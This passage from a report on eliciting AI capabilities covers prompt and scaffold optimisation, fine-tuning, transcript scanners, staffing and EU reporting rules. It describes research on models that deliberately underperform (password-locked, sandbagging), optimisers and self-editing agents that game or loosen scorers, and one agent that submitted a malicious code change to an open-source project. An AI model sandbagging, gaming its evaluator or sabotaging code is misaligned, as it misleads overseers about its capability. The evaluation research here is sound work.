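These scores are probably somewhat too high, because the search and the final test used the same 89 tasks. Lee and colleagues argue that splitting such a small benchmark would have weakened the search, and that other teams also tune on it repeatedly. That is reasonable in a leaderboard contest, but an evaluator estimating what a model can do would still need new tasks.

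### Do the discoveries carry over?

If a discovered scaffold works on new tasks and models, one expert team could run the search and everyone else could use the result. Lee and colleagues tested this for text classification. They searched on three datasets and applied the scaffold they found to nine others, where it averaged 73.1%. The best human-designed scaffold averaged 70.2%, and a plain prompt without examples averaged 67.0%. The discovered scaffold came first or tied for first on six of the nine datasets.

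For maths, the search produced a scaffold that finds similar solved problems and adds them to the prompt. Lee and colleagues chose it using one model, then also tested it on four others. On 200 olympiad-level problems, it raised the five models' average score from 34.1% to 38.8%. Ordinary keyword retrieval reached 37.5%, so most of the gain came from adding retrieval, and the automated search contributed the remaining 1.3 points.

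Optimised prompts sometimes transfer between models, but not reliably. Agrawal and colleagues used GEPA to optimise prompts for Qwen3 8B, then gave them unchanged to GPT-4.1 mini, which gained 9 points on average, compared with 12 from prompts optimised for it. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) found that GEPA's prompts worked best on the model they were optimised for and did not reliably help others. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, hand-written prompts beat GEPA's on both benchmarks.

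The difference may lie in what the optimised prompts contain. Advice on what a second search should look for helps almost any model, but an instruction that corrects one model's habit may not help the next. If so, a framework can safely keep the parts of an optimised prompt that explain the task, but should redo the rest for each new model. Redoing them is easily affordable at $86 for six benchmarks, at least for short tasks.

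### Fine-tuning as elicitation

Fine-tuning trains the model a little further, which changes its weights as well as its instructions. As an elicitation method, it relies on the training being too brief to teach a difficult skill from scratch. If a few dozen examples raise the score a lot, the model probably had most of the ability already. That inference is stronger when the examples and the test cover different topics.

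Nobody knows an ordinary model's true ability, so nobody can say how much of it an elicitation method has missed. Researchers get around this by building models with a hidden ability. A password-locked model has learned to answer well when its prompt contains a password, and badly otherwise. Its score with the password is the score a perfect elicitation method should reach without it. If the model scores 65% with the password and 25% without, a method that raises the score without the password to 55% has recovered 30 of the 40 hidden percentage points.

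*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from a narrow field. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge the model's answers, reinforcement learning (training that rewards better answers) often worked too, though less reliably.

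*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning with prompting and with activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs. It tested these methods on password-locked models and on a tougher "circuit-broken" kind, whose training also changes the model's internal representations when the password is missing. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability of both kinds of model, while steering did not. On programming tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the circuit-broken model.

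One plausible reason is that a program has to be correct throughout, so the prompt has to keep working for much longer than it does for a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter. Long agent tasks are more like programming in this respect. An optimiser's failure to find better prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

These artificial cases may make fine-tuning look better than it is. The researchers put the lock in by fine-tuning, so it is not very surprising that more fine-tuning can remove it. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), in which a team of auditors looked for deliberately underperforming models, similarly warns that password-locked models may be easier to elicit than a model that underperforms because of goals it developed in training or because of its own reasoning. The study had ten test models and one team of auditors, too few to estimate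 how often such methods succeed. The auditors used several promising techniques only after they knew which models were deliberately underperforming.

Later methods have the same problem. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) looks for the internal components that behave differently when a model is underperforming. This requires an example of the model behaving honestly. An evaluator who knew the model's password could use it to produce one, but would then have no need for the method. The researchers instead write the opening of the model's reply, which recovers part of its ability, and use the result as the honest example. They too tested the method on password-locked and circuit-broken models.

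Fine-tuning is not always the strongest method when a model's capabilities haven't been deliberately hidden. In the GEPA experiments, reinforcement learning with 24,000 runs per benchmark raised Qwen3 8B's average by 3.7 points, while GEPA raised it by 9.6 with far fewer runs. Reinforcement learning did clearly better on only one benchmark, a set of competition maths problems. However, it mostly used a form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added weights, so heavier training might have gained more.

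An outside evaluator can fine-tune an open-weight model, but needs the developer's help or a fine-tuning service to fine-tune a commercial one. Fine-tuning also requires correct demonstrations, which few people can write for dangerous tasks. Prompt optimisers and scaffold search need only ordinary access to the model.

### Scanners that read transcripts

Scanners help with a different shortage, the limited time of people who can read transcripts well. The UK AI Security Institute and Meridian Labs built Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for writing and running scanners. Researchers from the Institute, METR and other organisations, including the Institute's US counterpart at NIST, used it for the worked example in their joint guide.

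In that example, Dubois and colleagues built a scanner for refusals on security puzzles. It reads each transcript in full, because a model may refuse early and comply later, and puts it in one of four categories: the agent tried in earnest, refused at first but made progress, avoided the task without saying so, or never attempted it. In the first trials, the scanner sometimes carried on with the puzzle instead of grading the transcript, so the researchers had to reword its instructions.

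Scanners also report things that are not in the transcript. Asking for the passage that supports each finding reduces this error and makes the finding easy to check. Scanners are weaker on long transcripts too, so the guide recommends splitting them when the question allows it.

Scanners' accuracy relative to human readers depends on what they look for. Dubois and colleagues say that scanners show promise on some signs, such as open attempts to cheat the scorer, but that subtler signs are harder to detect. They ask evaluators to measure each scanner's accuracy separately, and to repeat the measurement whenever the scanner's underlying model changes. People label a sample of transcripts, ideally without seeing the scanner's answers, and the evaluator compares their labels with those answers. The sample has to include transcripts the scanner didn't flag so that the evaluator can find what it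 missed.

Even an accurate scanner can give a misleading count. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a refusal, and that the scanner catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag 45 real refusals and about 48 false ones. An evaluator who reported the raw count would put the refusal rate at 9% when it is 5%. The flagged transcripts are still an excellent reading list, because the evaluator can find 90% of the refusals by reading about 93 transcripts instead of 1,000.

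A junior evaluator could probably label refusals, which are fairly easy to recognise. Dubois and colleagues let one researcher label them alone. More subjective questions need several human readers, because readers will often disagree, and specialised topics need people who know the field. Deciding whether a tool or the model caused a failure is probably a question of this kind. An expert could still cover more transcripts than before, by using a few hundred labels to check a scanner that then reads thousands.

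Dubois and colleagues suggest GEPA as one way to improve scanners' prompts. *HALLMARK* (2026) tried this on a similar task, checking whether citations are genuine. GEPA improved Claude Haiku 4.5's performance, but Haiku still did worse than larger models that used the ordinary prompt. A team that can afford a stronger model for its scanner should probably try that before optimising the prompt.

A scanner looks for what someone has set it up to find, so it can miss a new kind of failure. Dubois and colleagues recommend an "other" category for cases that fit none of the definitions, but a person still has to read those cases and decide what they mean. In one UK AI Security Institute evaluation, an agent submitted a malicious code change to a real open-source project. To find out what had happened and whether it had happened elsewhere, staff combined automated scanning of all the runs with manual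 analysis by experts.

### What a person still supplies

The table is inferred from these studies. None of them compared a beginner and an expert using the same software.

| Method | What the software does | What a person supplies | Sign of a false gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt optimiser | Writes and tests instructions | Tuning tasks, a scorer and useful feedback | The gain vanishes on the evaluation set |
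| Scaffold search | Diagnoses failures and rewrites code | Starting scaffolds, rules on what the code may change, tasks with room to improve | The code contains task names or answers |
| Fine-tuning | Adjusts the weights | Access to the weights, and demonstrations or a reliable judge | The gain appears only on tasks like the training examples |
| Scanner | Reads every transcript | Definitions and human labels | No passage supports the finding |

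Setting up a search also takes skill. Lee and colleagues found that the written instructions for their coding agent affected the results more than the number of rounds did. They advise running several short searches just to improve those instructions. They also recommend choosing tasks on which the starting scaffold does poorly, since a search can improve little if the model already passes nearly everything.

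In *HERO* (2026), other researchers reused Meta-Harness on four programming benchmarks and had to make many of the same decisions. They adapted the code to their data, picked 50 or 100 tasks for diagnosis, set a limit on the number of runs, and kept the original scaffold when no new one did better. A junior evaluator could copy these settings, but would need some experience to know whether they suited a different benchmark.

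The scoring signal needs the most care, because an optimiser will search for whatever scores well. Agrawal and colleagues showed this by reversing GEPA's goal, so that it searched for prompts that made GPT-5 Mini fail. GEPA's prompt kept the original instructions but added trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins. GPT-5 Mini's score on competition maths fell from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model ended its replies with the placeholder text from the instructions instead of a number.

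A faulty scorer can also lead a search to overstate a model's capability, because an optimiser can raise the reported score by finding more invalid successes as well as by closing the elicitation gap. If the scorer accepts cheating, the search will favour prompts and scaffolds that encourage it. An evaluation set with the same fault won't expose the problem, because the cheating works there too.

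The risk is greater when the software can also edit the harness. *Harness-Aware Self-Evolving* (2026) trains a small model to improve its own scaffold and studies how it can repair the code that evaluates it. Automatic repairs could save evaluators a lot of work, since scoring bugs have lowered several published results. But making the scorer more lenient raises the score whether or not the old scorer was wrong, so someone other than the model has to decide whether the change fixes a real bug.

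Lee and colleagues inspected their discovered scaffolds by hand and searched the code for task-specific text. This can catch answers that the agent has written into a scaffold. It would probably miss an innocent-looking instruction that makes the model more likely to exploit the scorer, because that effect shows up only in the transcripts of successful runs.

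## How can a team with few elicitation experts limit the error?

An organisation with one or two experienced evaluators can't put them on every test, so it has to decide which parts of the work they should spend their time on. No published study appears to have compared staffing arrangements by the scores they produce. The evidence is limited to a few descriptions of practice, mostly from the UK AI Security Institute, and inference from how runs go wrong.

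### Where to put the experts

*Research Scientist*, a May 2025 job advertisement that still used the Institute's old name, the AI Safety Institute, describes a specialist Post-Training Team that works to raise models' performance in all the Institute's risk areas. One group builds tools and scaffolds for agents, and another builds pipelines for fine-tuning. A central team like this has to learn how a new model behaves only once. For example, if the model refuses by submitting an apology as its answer, the teams testing hacking and biology can use the same fix. But the specialists may not know the tasks well enough to notice that an agent picked the wrong database, and every testing team is likely to want their help in the same few days before a release.

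An expert inside each testing team gets to know the tasks and can answer junior colleagues' questions. But the organisation then needs as many experts as it has teams, and two of them may each spend a week on the same refusal problem. The UK AI Security Institute has a working group to coordinate its elicitation work, alongside its written protocol. A working group spreads what the experts know but doesn't increase the time they have available.

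An expert can review a sample of failed transcripts in a few hours. Suppose one fixable fault, such as a tool that hangs, caused a fifth of a run's failures. An expert who reads ten failures chosen at random has about a 90% chance of seeing it. At 15 minutes each, that takes two and a half hours. A fault that caused only 5% of the failures would appear in a sample of ten about 40% of the time, so this review usually finds common faults but misses many rarer ones. The expert should also read a few successes, because cheating that worked is scored as a success.

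The best time for this review is after a small pilot on the tuning set, when problems are still easy to fix. A good log makes the review faster, because an expert can read a page of notes in minutes and notice, for example, that the team tried only one scaffold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks evaluators who refine a test to document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

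Apprenticeship takes more expert time at first, but it is the only one of these arrangements meant to produce more experts. The Institute's advertisement offers mentorship and coaching from managers and technical leads, and its selection criteria include the ability to learn through coaching. The Institute also asks for experience in machine learning research or engineering, so the advertisement is little evidence of how far coaching alone can take a beginner. The best evidence for the value of personal contact is still Collins's laser study, which is only loosely comparable to elicitation.

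An expert can train juniors while reviewing failed runs. If juniors write down why they think each run failed before the expert gives an opinion, the team can count how often their explanations match the expert's. A junior who matches the expert on 45 of 50 failures can probably sort the next batch alone. The counts would also show how consistently people apply METR's classes of failure.

In a team with one expert and several juniors, the expert could sensibly spend the first days on each new model's pilot runs, because a model's habits can affect every later test. The juniors would then run the evaluations, and the expert would review samples. This plan is a judgement based on the evidence in earlier sections, and no one has tested it.

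### Checks that a junior evaluator can run

METR advises evaluators to run their whole procedure on a reference model before testing a new one, and to check that the score is in line with reasonable expectations. A junior evaluator can do this with any older model that has a trustworthy published score on the same benchmark from a similar setup. If the published score is 70% and the junior evaluator gets 55% on 100 tasks, something is probably wrong, because the standard error is below 5 points. A score of 66% could easily be due to chance.

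Reproducing a published score shows that a team's sandbox, tools, limits and scorer work about as well as the publisher's, but the setup may still not suit the new model. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, an evaluator could have reproduced older models' official scores with the same harness that later limited GPT-6 Astra's performance.

METR also suggests that a team try its elicitation procedure on a password-locked model, which would show how much of a known ability the procedure fails to recover. Someone has to build the locked model, but one expert could do that for many teams.

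Low success on easy tasks is another warning sign that a beginner can look for. METR expects success to follow an S-shaped curve, from nearly 100% on the easiest tasks to nearly zero on the hardest. Suppose a model solves 65% of the tasks that take a person under five minutes, 60% of those that take up to half an hour, and 20% of those that take more than two hours. A model that can solve so many half-hour tasks should rarely fail a five-minute one for lack of ability. The beginner should read the failures on the shortest tasks first, since a refusal, a broken tool or an ambiguous instruction probably caused many of them.

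The same plot can reveal a score that is too high, because METR treats successes on very hard tasks as a possible sign of lucky guessing. The plot depends on somebody's estimates of difficulty, and some tasks are harder for an agent than for a person, for instance when a website blocks automated visitors. METR counts such an unintended obstacle as a bug in the task, so the junior would still have found something to fix.

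A team can plot the share of tasks solved against the tokens spent to see whether the token budget is too small. If the curve is flat at the budget limit and the model still fails easy tasks, something other than the budget is probably causing the failures.

These checks look for signs of trouble, but a second team that tries to beat the result can also find an improvement that nobody had thought of. METR suggests using such a team to test the first team's claims afterwards. A second team found such an improvement with CORE-Bench. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), something similar has happened in safety testing, where third parties have used scaffolding to reveal greater cyber capabilities in some models than pre-release testing had measured. How often a second team succeeds is unknown.

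For a fair comparison, the second team needs the same model version and token budget as the first, and both setups should run on the same unseen tasks. The second team should probably start without the first team's notes, so that it doesn't inherit the same assumptions, and read them after a day or two. If a second junior with the same framework and guide can't beat the first score, that is weak evidence that nobody could.

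Two readers can also estimate how many spurious failures they have both missed, using capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals. Suppose the two separately read the same failed runs. One finds 12 spurious failures, the other finds 10, and 8 are on both lists. The second reader found two thirds of the first reader's cases. If the second reader finds two thirds of all cases, the total is about 15, of which the pair have found 14. The real total is probably higher, because a subtle failure is hard for both to spot.

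### Bounties and open competitions

A team without enough experts can offer outsiders prize money to elicit a model's capabilities. Petrov and Volkov ran their 2025 contests, which had a $7,500 prize pool, partly to test this idea. They propose regularly using elicitation bounties alongside in-house work.

For the first contest, they chose challenges that a program could complete on its own machine, to make entry easy. Using earlier tests of Palisade's own agent, they aimed for a difficulty at which AI would solve about half the challenges, but every agent solved at least 70%. The best AI entry ranked 20th among 403 registered teams, most of them human.

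The in-house forecast was clearly too low, but the first contest doesn't show that outsiders were needed to correct it, since Palisade's own Claude Code entry tied for the most challenges solved. The second contest is better evidence that outsiders are needed, because an outside team scored far higher than Palisade and made the weakness of its setup obvious.

The prize pool understates what such work costs. The outside team had spent about 500 hours on its agent, so even the entire $7,500 would have paid it only $15 an hour. It had presumably built the agent for other reasons, and an organiser can't count on finding such a team for every subject.

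Recruitment was also difficult. Petrov and Volkov invited nine start-ups that build hacking AI, three researchers and two frontier laboratories. One researcher and one laboratory accepted, but none of the start-ups did. One other start-up and three individuals got in touch without being invited. Only one outside AI team entered the second contest.

Contestants also picked their own models, so the results show what the best available AI could do rather than what a particular model could do. To measure a particular model, an evaluator would have to make everyone use it. Few developers would give strangers an unreleased model, and nobody should publish tasks that teach people to make weapons, so open contests suit released models and harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks. A cash prize for a high score also gives contestants a reason to exploit the scorer, so the organiser still needs someone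 who can check the winning transcripts.

### The EU Code of Practice

Formal commitments in the European Union now cover some of these questions about effort and staffing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is for companies whose general-purpose models could pose large-scale risks, such as cyberattacks or help with weapons. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes it as a voluntary tool to help industry comply with the EU's AI Act.

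Companies that sign commit to "at least a state-of-the-art level of model elicitation", and the Code defines the state of the art as going beyond best practice. They must minimise the risk of under-elicitation and the risk that a model deceives its evaluators. At the least, their elicitation has to match two things:

- the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the company's risk scenarios;
- the expected use of the model, including equivalent scaffolds or tools.

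A default run could meet this standard only if someone had shown that it does as well as those misusers and those products would.

The Code also requires evaluation teams to combine technical expertise with knowledge of the risk in question. It lists three indications of either: a PhD, recognised publications or equivalent research or engineering experience; having designed a published evaluation method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a directly relevant field. None of these requires experience of elicitation, so a team of biologists with doctorates and a competent programmer might look well qualified even if none of them had ever improved an agent. The requirement that independent external evaluators be "technically skilled and experienced in conducting model evaluations" comes closer. These requirements seem to apply to teams as a whole, so a team could include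 juniors who work under an experienced colleague.

The provisions on resources may improve elicitation more than those on qualifications. Evaluation teams must have enough computing power for long runs and reruns, and enough engineering support to find and fix software bugs or refusals that could artificially lower a capability estimate. These are what METR calls spurious failures. Teams must also have access, as appropriate, to the model version with the fewest safety restrictions. This access can replace some elicitation skill, because evaluators have fewer refusals to work around.

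The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and methods, which is close to the month that METR hoped an experienced small team would need. In practice, external evaluators have had much less time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the UK Institute and Apollo Research, another evaluation organisation, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An expert with four days may do no more than a junior with four weeks, so a hurried schedule can waste the expertise a company has worked to find.

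The Code lets a company go ahead without a qualified external evaluator if it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still couldn't appoint one. The company then has to take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Companies must tell the EU's AI Office how they elicited the model and supply at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If a model refuses in 30% of attempts, as one did in the UK Institute's transcript study, five random transcripts have an 83% chance of including a refusal. For a fault that affects 5% of attempts, the chance is 23%. The AI Office can ask for more samples, but it needs its own experts to recognise any faults in them.

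### Matching the misuser

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains why evaluators need to match misusers. Evaluators stand in for the people who might misuse a model. Their score is a reasonable upper bound on what those people could achieve if the evaluators are better at elicitation and put in at least as much work, but not if they fall short in either respect.

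Redwood Research gives the example of a red team (people who play the attacker) of 100 full-time contractors. The team probably outnumbers the terrorists who act alone and is probably more skilled, so its results can put an upper limit on the threat they pose. It can't match everyone in the world who experiments with an open model, but it can read the methods they publish, which is also how a lone attacker would learn of them.

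A junior evaluator with three days might match a casual misuser, but an organised group could put in far more work. In its provisions on protecting models from theft, the Code describes outside attackers as roughly ten experienced security professionals who work for several months with up to €1 million. Ten people working for three months is about 600 person-days, compared with 80 for four evaluators working for 20 business days. Thieves are not the same as misusers, and evaluators may have better access to the model, but they would still need to explain why their effort is enough despite a gap of that size.

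Evaluators who are more skilled than misusers may still get a lower score from a model if the misusers have ten times as many hours. To rule this out, the evaluators would have to show that further work had stopped raising the score, for example because a second team found almost nothing to add.

The bound also weakens over time as outsiders develop better scaffolds. Redwood Research recommends rerunning the evaluations as methods advance, which works best when the developer keeps the model on its own servers and can still restrict it. The rerun has to use the new methods, because a junior evaluator who repeats last year's default run on the same model will get about the same score even if misusers have become much better at eliciting its capabilities.

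This argument applies only to human attackers. Redwood Research treats the danger that a model deliberately hides its abilities as a separate problem, and a red team can be large and skilled enough to match human attackers without solving it.

### Stating the effort and the margin

Readers can judge whether the evaluators matched the misuser only if they know how much work went into the score. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) provides a checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests, developed in consultation with 23 experts. Among other things, a report should give the exact model version, the active safety measures, the elicitation techniques, the number of runs, the results under alternative conditions, and a prediction of performance in the near future. The checklist grades only the reporting, so a poor default run can get full marks if the evaluators describe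 it honestly.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* adds that evaluators should state whether a test represents a typical, sophisticated or malicious user. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every result. For a model that gets 83 of 100 questions right, the 95% interval runs from 74% to 89%.

That interval describes how the same setup would do on similar questions. It doesn't include the elicitation gap, and a reader who takes 89% as the most the model could do has misunderstood it. A short statement of effort next to the score helps prevent this. For example:

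*The model solved 38 of 100 unseen tasks (95% interval 29% to 48%). One evaluator with no earlier elicitation experience spent three days on a ReAct agent with a shell and 5 million tokens per task. The score was still rising at the limit. An experienced colleague read ten failures. No second team has tried to beat the result.*

A safety margin turns those caveats into a number. Let R be the valid score, u the allowance for chance, m the allowance for better elicitation, and T the score at which the model would count as dangerous. The evaluators can call the model safely below the threshold only if

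R + u + m < T.

In the example, R is 38 and u is 10. If T is 60, the model passes when m is zero and fails when m is 15. The Code requires a margin that accounts for under-elicitation and other uncertainties, but lets the company choose the margin's size.

The margin can easily be wrong if a team copies it from another model because it lacks the experts to measure its own. On the same GAIA questions, the best scaffold beat the default by 6 points for GPT-5.5 and by 14 to 28 points for Claude Opus 4.7. The same improvement also adds a different number of points depending on the starting score. If all the tasks are about equally hard, doubling the odds of solving each one raises a model's score from 5% to about 10%, from 50% to 67%, or from 90% to 95%. The margin also depends on who did the original elicitation. If experts measured it by improving on their own work, it covers only what they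 had missed, and a junior would probably miss more.

The team's own past evaluations are a better source for the margin. METR suggests checking projections against how agents perform later, and a team could check its margins the same way. Suppose that, in ten past evaluations by junior staff, later work raised the scores by 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 31 points. The average is about 9, but a margin of 9 would have been too small in three of the ten cases. For a dangerous capability, the team should use a margin near the top of that range, and even 31 points may be too small because the later work may have missed some of the model's capability.

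A large margin makes more results fail the test, and the team can assign its experts to those results. With a threshold of 60, an allowance of 10 for chance and a margin of 30, a junior's score of 12% needs no further work, while a score of 35% should go to the expert. This rule works only if the basic checks have passed. On ARC-AGI-3, switching the harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by as much as 80 points, which is more than any margin a team would normally choose.
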